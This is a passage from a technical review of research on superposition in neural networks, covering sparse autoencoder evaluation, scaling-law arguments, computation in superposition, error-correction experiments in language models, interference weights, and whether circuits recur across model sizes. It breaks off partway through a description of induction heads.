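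Scores for predicting a property from a few latents were the most reliable, but they saturate easily. On synthetic data, nearly all the SAEs predicted single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average cosine similarity between their latents and the matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check the scores for interpretability and fact editing against known features, because they require real text or a real language model. Therefore, neither a high score on the standard tests nor a large number of latents with high scores establishes that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

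### Loss and width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, made an argument that doesn't depend on SAEs. Language models' loss falls along a regular curve as they get larger. If a model stores too many features for its width, interference between them should add to the loss, and wider models should have less interference. They worked out the expected curve in a toy network and compared it with real models.

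Their network is a version of the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues in which some features are more common than others. The i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α makes the rare features rarer. They also added a training term that either shrinks the feature vectors or pulls their lengths towards 1. With strong shrinking, the network stored about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest, which they call weak superposition. When the term pulled lengths towards 1, the network stored all the features with overlapping directions, which they call strong superposition.

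In the weak case, the loss comes from dropped features and depends on how common they are. For a network of width m, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1) if α is greater than 1. In the strong case, the loss comes from interference and depends on the squared dot products between feature directions. For random directions of length 1, these average 1/m, because the squares of each vector's m components add up to 1. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss. The toy networks followed this rule unless α was large, in which case the loss fell faster.

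Liu and colleagues then measured the loss of models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four text datasets. They fitted the formula

L = C/mᵃ + constant

with the same C and a throughout, and a separate constant for each combination of family and dataset. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

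To apply the theory to language models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the model's final matrix as that feature's direction, which they call a "naive mapping". All the rows had nonzero length, and the vocabulary was much larger than the models' width, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition.

This part of the argument follows almost from counting alone, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and 50,000 nonzero vectors can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. The same is true before training, when the token vectors are random. The mean squared overlap between the trained vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as the theory predicts. But random vectors have the same overlap, so this doesn't show that training arranged them in any particular way.

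Tokens are also an easy case, because each position in a text holds only one. If there is no noise and the decoder only has to pick the nearest point, two dimensions can store any number of features that never occur together, as points around a circle. The token argument doesn't cover features that are active at the same time, such as "this is a name" and "this name has appeared before". The superposition hypothesis is more interesting for those features.

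The loss fit is more informative because it could have failed. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies have an α of about 1. If models stored only the most common tokens and dropped the rest, the loss would fall much more slowly with width than it does. But a curve close to 1/m could have other causes. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parameters do the same job with independent errors, and averaging those errors also gives a loss proportional to 1/m. They consider this theory less relevant to language models because it applies to networks with more parameters than necessary.

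Depth is a more serious difficulty, because larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers. In the larger models Liu and colleagues studied, the number of parameters grew about as m³, so depth must have grown roughly in proportion to width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that loss is inversely proportional to depth, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. If depth grows in proportion to width, this effect alone would make loss fall roughly as 1/m.

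Liu and colleagues acknowledge that loss depends on both width and depth, but argue that a well-designed model balances the two, so superposition matters in any case. They assume that the part of the loss due to width comes from interference, which is what the fit was meant to test. Comparing models of different widths but the same depth would provide better evidence. The theory also predicts that the curve ends once the width reaches the number of features, which is the vocabulary size if tokens are the only features.

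Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on this conclusion in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. They cite Liu and colleagues for the "strong superposition regime of production models" and study how it would affect training. Their toy network receives 1,024 features through a fixed random matrix with fewer dimensions, so it has superposition from the start. In the middle of training, its loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to time, whatever the feature frequencies. Without superposition, the decline depended on the frequencies and could be much slower. The experiment assumes superposition, so it can't show that language models have it. Chen, Chen and colleagues also cite the latents from *Scaling Monosemanticity* as evidence that models learn millions of concepts, although Templeton and colleagues had used superposition as a reason to look for those latents.

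### When features occur together

The features in these toy models are independent of one another. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on features that occur together as words do in real writing. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the", and each training example lists which of these words appear in a stretch of text. The features are therefore known, as in the original toy model.

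Interference can help when features occur together. Suppose "Wall" and "Street" always appear together, and the network gives both the same direction, with a length of 1/√2. When both are present, each contributes 1/2 to its own output and 1/2 to the other's, so both outputs are correctly 1. One dimension is then enough for two features, without a ReLU to remove errors. But if "Wall" appears alone, both outputs are 1/2.

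This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Storing features separately and filtering out the interference requires directions with a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about 1 per feature. Storing only the m main patterns in the data requires squared weights that total about m, however many features there are. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours shared directions. In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, where features are independent and sharing a direction brings no such benefit, weight decay caused features to be dropped instead.

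The months formed a circle, like the one in GPT-2 small. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the circle was already present in the word counts before training. The network placed "Christmas" near December, so "December" in a text strengthened the signal for "Christmas". If a text mentioned all the months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

The network relied heavily on context to reconstruct some words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the texts that contained the word.

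In one network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a recovery test with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear decoder. Nobody has reported this kind of count for a language model, using a list of features, a threshold and both types of decoder.

Correlation between features also makes such a count harder to interpret. If the presence of 10,000 words varied along only 800 independent dimensions, a network with 800 dimensions could store every word exactly. It would have more features than dimensions, but no more independent information than its dimensions allow. The weekday circle raises the same problem, because whether it involves superposition depends on whether one counts seven days or one cycle.

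A circle can also form without any superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on tasks where the inputs were uncorrelated. One network learned modular addition, and another learned to give the direction from one American city to another. The second network arranged the cities as on a map, and a linear probe could read the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on. When the researchers removed everything except these coordinates, the network still answered 93% of the questions correctly. The map exists because the task requires two numbers for each city, which two dimensions can hold.

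The weekday circle in Mistral 7B could have either origin, because the names of the days occur together in text and Mistral also uses the circle to calculate with days. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a structure matches the way its features occur together, but they have not done this for a language model. The autoencoders trained on word lists have no attention and only reconstruct their input, so those experiments show that correlations are enough to produce clusters and circles, but they don't establish that correlations produce the ones in language models. The experiments do explain why language models might have superposition without the regular pentagons and tetrahedra of the original toy model.

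### An estimate based on entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure the amount of superposition in a network without a list of its features. Counting SAE latents treats a latent that hardly ever fires the same as one that fires constantly, so they weight each latent by how much it is used:

1. Train an SAE on a layer's activations.
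2. Add up each latent's activation over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ.
3. Calculate the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and the effective number of features F = eᴴ.
4. Divide F by the number of neurons N. A ratio above 1 indicates superposition.

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6.

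The measure worked well on toy models. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 networks that squeezed 20 features through 5 neurons, and the values they calculated from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with those from the networks' weights. The measure also gave plausible results for small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, F/N rose to about 1, and then performance collapsed. They attribute this to a lack of sparsity, since such tasks use most of their features on every input. The toy theory predicts little superposition under those conditions.

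For a language model, they used SAEs that Marks and colleagues had trained on Pythia-70M. The second MLP block had the highest value. About 21,000 latents were active there, and the paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in one place and about 10,000 (20 per neuron) in another. Both are far more than the number of neurons.

F still depends on the SAE as well as on the network. In a synthetic example from Engels and colleagues, an SAE with ten latents spread its directions around a circle in two dimensions. If all ten had equal shares, F would be 10 and F/N would be 5, although two dimensions are enough to represent the circle perfectly. In one experiment, F levelled off as the SAE grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if it was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing networks under identical settings, not for finding the absolute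 number of features.

They used it this way to test a prediction from the original toy model. Elhage and colleagues had found that superposition made their toy networks easier to fool with slightly altered inputs. If the same is true of other networks, adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist such inputs, should reduce superposition.

Bereska and colleagues measured how adversarial training changed the effective number of features in image classifiers. When the networks had to distinguish only two classes of image, the number increased, at most doubling. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers reached up to four times their original number.

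They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity loses some. Some results didn't fit this pattern, such as networks that gained features under mild adversarial training and lost them under stronger training. The results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. They give less clear evidence about superposition itself, because they compare each network with a version that had no adversarial training. A wide layer that goes from 0.3 effective features per neuron to 0.6 has twice as many, but by this measure it still has no superposition.

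## Do language models compute in superposition?

Storing a feature is only useful if later layers can calculate with it. To finish the Mary prompt, GPT-2 small has to combine properties such as "this token is a name" and "this name has appeared before". A weighted sum can't do this, because no weighted sum of two yes-or-no values is 1 when both are yes and 0 otherwise. Computation in superposition means doing such calculations with more features than neurons or dimensions. Mathematical constructions show that networks can do it, and some small networks learn to. The evidence for language models is less direct. It consists mainly of signs that several models treat some directions specially and measurements on a one-layer transformer.

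### Why computing is harder than storing

A network that only stores features can tolerate some interference, because it has to read out each feature only once. In a longer calculation, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so errors can grow. If each layer tripled an error that began at 0.01, the error would exceed 0.8 after four layers, making a 0 hard to distinguish from a 1.

The simplest nonlinear calculation is AND, which is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). But computing AND for every pair of 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons if each pair had its own neuron.

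In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) found a method that uses far fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read off the AND of two features, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each feature has a 5% chance of being in any neuron's subset. About 25 neurons then contain both features of a given pair, and their average is as follows:

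| Active features | Average of the 25 neurons | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both features of the pair | 1 | 1 |
| Both, and one unrelated feature | About 1.05 | 1 |
| One of the pair, and one unrelated feature | About 0.05 | 0 |
| Two unrelated features | About 0.0025 | 0 |

The method uses the same 10,000 neurons for every pair. It depends on sparsity, because each additional active feature turns on more neurons. With 50 unrelated features active, the average would be about 1.6 when it should be 0.

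If the number of active features stays fixed, the number of neurons needed to keep every error below a chosen limit grows only as a power of log m, where m is the total number of features. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m. We can infer little about networks of a realistic size from these growth rates. Shi, Li and colleagues point out that the formula for inputs without superposition contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

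To chain many such layers, the network has to remove errors along the way. If every feature should be either 0 or 1, it can do this by rounding. For example, 2ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2ReLU(x − 0.75) gives 0 for any x below 0.25 and 1 for any x above 0.75. Rounding each feature separately would take two neurons per feature, but superposition is meant to handle more features than there are neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer of width d can correct about d^1.5 features at once by sharing neurons among them, provided that the initial interference is small.

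Their main result alternates these error-correction layers with layers that compute ANDs. Take a calculation with L steps and m features at each step, of which at most s are active. A network with 2L layers can carry it out for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, with a width of roughly

m^(2/3) × s²

leaving out logarithmic factors. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000. But if ten features are active at a time, s² multiplies this by 100, and the network needs as many neurons as there are features. The saving is therefore large only if very few features are active or m is enormous.

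The interference also has to be small for every input. It isn't enough that a linear probe can tell whether a feature is present. Hänni and colleagues give an example in which a probe can detect each of two features perfectly, but with such a narrow margin that no MLP layer can make their AND separable.

### How much can a network compute?

The number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a much lower limit on the number it can compute. They consider an architecture whose parameters can be set to output any list of m′ ANDs, in any order.

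The proof is easiest to see for a network that makes no errors. A list of m′ different ANDs can be arranged in m′! orders, and each order needs its own parameter setting. Distinguishing them takes about m′ log m′ bits. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with n² parameters of a few bits, then n² must be at least proportional to m′ log m′. This gives

n ≥ constant × √(m′ log m′)

or, the other way round, at most about n²/log n computed features for n neurons. Leaving out the constant, 4,096 neurons could compute about 1.4 million features. Adler and Shavit extend the limit to networks that make some errors. They also describe a network that comes close to it, with about √m′ log m′ neurons. It computes the ANDs exactly, so researchers can chain many copies without accumulating errors. The basic version assumes that very few features are active, and each additional active feature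 more than doubles the cost.

This limit doesn't apply to the network that Hänni and colleagues constructed, which computes all of the roughly m²/2 possible ANDs of m features with only about √m neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues explain that "all pairs" is always the same task, so the parameters don't have to record which ANDs to compute. The limit applies when one architecture has to handle many arbitrary lists of ANDs. A language model seems closer to that case, because it must learn which combinations of features matter out of a huge number of possibilities.

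Neither result shows that training finds such solutions. Evidence that it does has to come from how a network's trained weights behave, because probes alone are not enough. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable by some linear map. A probe for "a name, and repeated" could therefore succeed on a model that never uses that combination, just as many latents in SAEs with random encoders look interpretable.

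### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a toy network with 50 neurons to output ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. A network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the other 50 would have an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network had a lower error, so its 50 neurons seemed to be computing more than 50 functions.

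Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network wrote the 100 inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions and later read them out along the same directions. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.03, so each output also picked up about 3% of every other active input. The neurons could lower the loss by cancelling some of this leakage, without computing more ReLUs.

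Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the other inputs into each output. This allowed them to vary M directly:

- With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the 50-function solution on sparse inputs.
- When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without, its loss immediately went back to that of the 50-function solution. The mixing was therefore more than a temporary aid that helped training find a better solution.
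- As they increased the amount of mixing from zero, the advantage grew, up to a point.

The neurons also read from and wrote to directions that lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. This is good evidence that the mixing term produces the advantage, although it doesn't fully explain how. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand from M alone, and it also beat the 50-function solution but had a higher loss than the trained network. Shi, Li and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs.

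Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote both earlier papers, and Ferreira da Silva then found a version of the task that does seem to require computation in superposition, in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and changed the loss from the squared error to the fourth power of the error, known as L⁴.

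The fourth power matters because it gives more weight to large errors than squaring does. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The total squared error is 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so training would lead the network to compute only one function well. With the fourth power, the totals are 1 and 0.63, so training would spread the error across both functions.

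The trained networks behaved in this way. Those trained with squared error computed half of the functions and ignored the rest. Those trained with any of the higher exponents that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, computed all 100 functions about equally well. Under the L⁴ measure, the solution that ignores half the functions had 28 times the loss of the trained network.

The weights show how inputs share neurons. Each input has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it switches on, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights then map each pattern of active neurons back to the input that produced it. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto another input's codeword. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the strongest output switched to the second input. When they replaced all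 the weights with a formula that uses the codewords and three numbers, the loss rose by only 13%.

The outputs are systematically too small, by about a fifth on average according to Shi, Li and colleagues. An active input also affects the outputs for other inputs that share its neurons, and shrinking every output limits this interference. The network therefore computes 100 approximate functions, whereas the constructions of Adler and Shavit compute exact ones.

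### What training finds depends on the task and the loss

The contrast between squared error and L⁴ loss also appears in other experiments. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks of different widths and measured how much interference remained under the best possible linear readout. With L⁴ loss, the interference was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum. With squared error, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum, and some features could not be read by any linear rule.

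Random directions come almost as close to the minimum as trained ones, so being close to it doesn't mean that training has found a clever arrangement. Borobia and colleagues warn researchers against treating such a ratio as a sign of efficient learning. The result for squared error is more informative, because it shows that networks can fail to reach an arrangement that random directions would provide.

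But squared error doesn't always prevent a network from sharing neurons. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues was trained with squared error and still computed many functions with few neurons, though it had another ReLU at its output, which could remove some of the interference. In *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025), a network learned to share 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs. Three inputs were active at a time, and the squared-error loss gave extra weight to the rare cases where one or both inputs of a pair were active.

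Hänni and colleagues had studied this task in theory, but the network found a different solution from their sparse one. In the theoretical construction, each neuron ignores most inputs. In the trained network, every neuron responds to every input, with a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups. If each neuron also has a bias of 0.05, and no other inputs are active, their outputs are:

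| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | Only the first weight 0.1 | Only the second weight 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group.

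This solution would be hard to describe as a circuit in the usual sense, because every neuron contributes to every output and removing any one makes little difference. Newgas found that it appeared only when inputs were sparse. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs together.

Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but its form varies, and a small change in the loss can remove it. Language models are trained with logarithmic loss rather than squared error or L⁴, so these experiments don't show which solution they tend to learn.

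### Looking for error correction in language models

The theory predicts that if a network removes interference between layers, it will suppress small disturbances that look like noise but respond to those that look like a real feature. Researchers can test this without knowing the model's features.

Slightly changing one of a language model's activation vectors often has little effect on later layers until the change reaches a certain size. Researchers call this an activation plateau. Hänni and colleagues regarded the plateaus in GPT-2 small as weak evidence of error correction, and *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) is a more recent paper on the subject. A plateau alone could mean only that the model is robust to all small changes.

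Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore compared different directions of change. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B:

1. They took the residual stream at an early layer, at the last token of a short piece of web text, and rotated it gradually towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant.
2. They ran the rest of the model and measured how far the stream moved near the last layer, taking the median over 30 texts.
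3. They recorded the angle at which this response crossed a threshold, which marks the end of the plateau.
4. They repeated this for a second direction and for mixtures of the two, and compared the results.

Thirty-three of the directions, for concepts, natural languages and programming languages, came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, subtracting the average activation for sentences such as "She ran home" from the average for sentences such as "He ran home" gave a candidate direction for gender. Other directions came from SAE latents.

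To summarise the comparison, they fitted an exponent p. Let A and B be the amounts of change needed to leave the plateau along each direction alone. A mixture containing amounts a and b leaves the plateau when

(a/A)^p + (b/B)^p = 1

If A and B are equal and p is 2, this is the equation of a circle. An even mixture then leaves the plateau at the same total size as a pure change, so neither direction is special. If p is above 2, the model responds more readily to pure directions than to mixtures, and an even mixture has to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) to leave the plateau. That is about 6% larger for p = 2.42 and 12% larger for p = 3. If each direction had a completely independent threshold, p would be infinite and the mixture would have to be 41% larger.

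An exponent of 2 would be a problem for the theory because the model's response would then be quadratic. A quadratic has at most as many independent directions as the residual stream has dimensions, so it couldn't favour a larger number of feature directions over all their mixtures.

| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
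| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The most useful control uses differences between random pairs of activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built these directions in the same way as the contrastive ones, except that the paired texts had no concept in common. The higher exponent for contrastive directions therefore seems to come from their meaning rather than from subtracting activations. When the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The result for the optimised directions is weaker because its interval begins just above 2 and overlaps with that of the controls.

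They repeated the contrastive experiment in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. They also varied the layers, the threshold, the type of text and the measure of change. The mean p was between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. They tested the SAE latents only in Gemma.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured p for true features in a toy network with 1,024 neurons that removes noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 features. Directions that matched the true features gave a p of 3 to 3.4. When they rotated these directions until the cosine similarity with the true features was about 0.8, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The values in language models are therefore consistent with the candidate directions being imperfect copies of features with a higher p. But the toy network has two layers, yes-or-no features and an unusual activation function, and its weights are mostly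 random, with only a few settings tuned. The researchers do not rely much on the exact numbers.

They also discuss other explanations for the plateaus. Models might learn a general robustness unrelated to interference. Alternatively, normal activations might lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers might push disturbed activations back towards it. This would correct errors without treating features as fixed directions. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a p above 2 isn't enough to identify a feature.

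A p above 2 also doesn't require superposition. Even a network with a separate neuron for every feature, each with its own threshold, would respond more readily to pure directions than to mixtures. The experiment shows that six models treat directions for recognisable concepts differently from comparable directions without a recognisable meaning. The theory predicts this difference, and the experiment could have failed to find it, but the result doesn't show that the models compute more functions than they have neurons.

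### Interference weights in a toy model

Researchers can also look for computation in superposition through its side effects on the weights. If features share dimensions, the connections between them have to share dimensions too, and some connections will exist only as an unavoidable result of this sharing. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these connections, which they call interference weights, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

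They treated the toy autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* as a very simple circuit. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the matrix WᵀW contains the virtual weights from every input feature to every output. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to all others. When features share dimensions, as in the pentagon, the overlaps between their directions create nonzero weights from one feature to another's output.

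Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The weights from features to their own outputs were clearly positive in both copies, while the remaining weights were unrelated between the copies. In a more complicated toy model, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them.

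Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and its ideal value in a network with enough room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Applying either definition to every weight in a large model would take too much computation, but they think it should be feasible for small numbers of weights.

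Olah and colleagues describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence. They wrote it because interference weights make it hard to read a circuit directly from a model's weights. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by describing one prompt at a time. Olah and colleagues suspect that researchers who study a model's intentions can ignore interference weights. But these weights are still real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples.

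Anthropic's researchers had also seen signs of interference in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many virtual weights between transcoder latents went unused over millions of tokens because the two latents they connected were never active together. One would expect such weights if the network couldn't set each one separately. But the researchers hadn't measured whether the weights affected the model's loss, and a strange connection might only mean that a transcoder latent didn't match anything the model uses.

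### From "IN" to "utions"

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) addressed both problems with a transformer small enough for detailed measurements. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters, and it predicts ordinary English text and code. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents for the MLP block, then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

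Some of these weights connect an input token directly to an output token, so their meaning doesn't depend on a transcoder. There are 4,096 × 4,096 of them, or nearly 17 million, but they all come from two matrices with about a million numbers each, so training can't adjust one connection without affecting others.

For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the final token "E" follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still gives "E" a high probability because attention, the MLP block and the direct path all support it to some extent, while each most strongly supports a different wrong token.

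Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from an input token to output token j, they estimate it as

½w² × the average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is 1 if the input token is present and 0 otherwise, and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. A large weight can be ineffective if it points to a token that is always implausible in context. For example, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million changes the output far less than a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20%. By this formula, the smaller weight is almost 18,000 times as effective.

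A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when researchers remove it. In the example with a probability of 20%, removing the weight of 1 lowers the loss by about 0.14 when token j is wrong and raises it by about 0.86 when token j is right. The weight is therefore helpful if token j is right more than about 14% of the time. Since "utions" is never right after "IN", the weight between them can only be harmful. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the strongest weights from "IN", which explains why training hasn't removed it.

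The size of a virtual weight did not reliably indicate whether it was helpful. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to understand because they promoted parts of Chinese characters. For a latent that responds mostly to the ends of French words, the largest weights promoted Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful. Effectiveness was a better indicator. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, but those of middling effectiveness included both helpful and harmful weights.

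### Why so many helpful weights remain

If most virtual weights were interference, researchers could delete them and read the model's circuits from what was left. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
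| 85% | 0.07, which they round to 0.1 |

An increase of 0.01 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about 1% on average, and 0.07 nats means about 7%. The model can therefore lose most of its virtual weights and still predict almost as well. But the remaining 15% still amount to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of original parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly as many as the original parameters, the model became much worse.

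A more accurate way of choosing weights probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Some of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent of the sampled weights were still clearly helpful. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of original parameters. The estimate also leaves out the combined effects of removing many weights at once.

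Helpful virtual weights can outnumber parameters because one pattern in the original matrices can appear as many separate connections. Suppose the model has learned that tokens that end words tend to come before tokens that begin words. With 500 tokens of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, this rule would appear as 500,000 helpful weights between individual tokens. If the units were groups of tokens, one connection would be enough. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference won't by itself make a model readable, and that researchers probably also need better units.

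This experiment is the most direct evidence so far that superposition affects the connections in a transformer trained on text. It shows that a model passes many connections through few dimensions, which measurably harms some predictions. This is a narrower claim than the theory of computation in superposition makes. Because the direct path from "IN" to "utions" is linear, the experiment doesn't show that the MLP block computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

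It is also unclear how common harmful weights are in large models. These models have wider residual streams, which should reduce interference, but they probably also represent more features. Measuring helpfulness directly takes a lot of compute even in the tiny model, where reliably finding the sign of a single weight's effect took a billion tokens. A dictionary of 10 million latents would have up to 100 trillion pairs to test. For their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute, based on how strongly two latents are active together. A similar measure gave much the same results as effectiveness in the tiny model, which is a reason to use it at larger scale. Researchers could check it in large models by measuring the helpfulness of a small sample of weights.

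## Do circuits found in small transformers recur in larger ones?

Anyone who claims that a circuit recurs in another model has to say what stays the same. Researchers would not expect a larger model to contain the exact connection from "IN" to "utions", or the same 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Even a second GPT-2 small, trained from another random seed, could perform the same task with differently numbered heads, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary.

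### Five ways to match

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits from two models can correspond:

| Axis | The circuits match if |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job, so that removing either one changes behaviour in the same way |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training |
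| Positional | They are in similar layers, counted from the start or as a share of the model's depth |
| Relational | Their parts interact in similar ways with each other and with the rest of the model |
| Configurational | They correspond to similar structures in the weights or activations |

Trott thinks function is probably the only one of these that two circuits must share to count as the same. The other four show how similar the circuits are.

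Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. The Pythia models suit this test because each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, has nine training runs with different random seeds. Trott calculated each head's average attention from a token to the previous one in ten English stories, at 16 points in training.

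The heads formed at nearly the same time in all the models, between about 500 and 2,000 training steps, or roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and the strongest head in each attended more to the previous token. The layer in which the heads formed varied more than the timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, they appeared in layer 3 with some random seeds and layer 4 with others, and their depth was not very consistent across model sizes.

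The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between model sizes. These figures are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

### Induction heads in a two-layer model

Induction heads are the best-supported example of a circuit that recurs. They continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a passage mentions "the Dursleys", which the model splits into "Durs" and "leys", and "Durs" later appears again. In a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, two heads work together to predict "leys":

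1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "leys" now also records that "Durs" came before.
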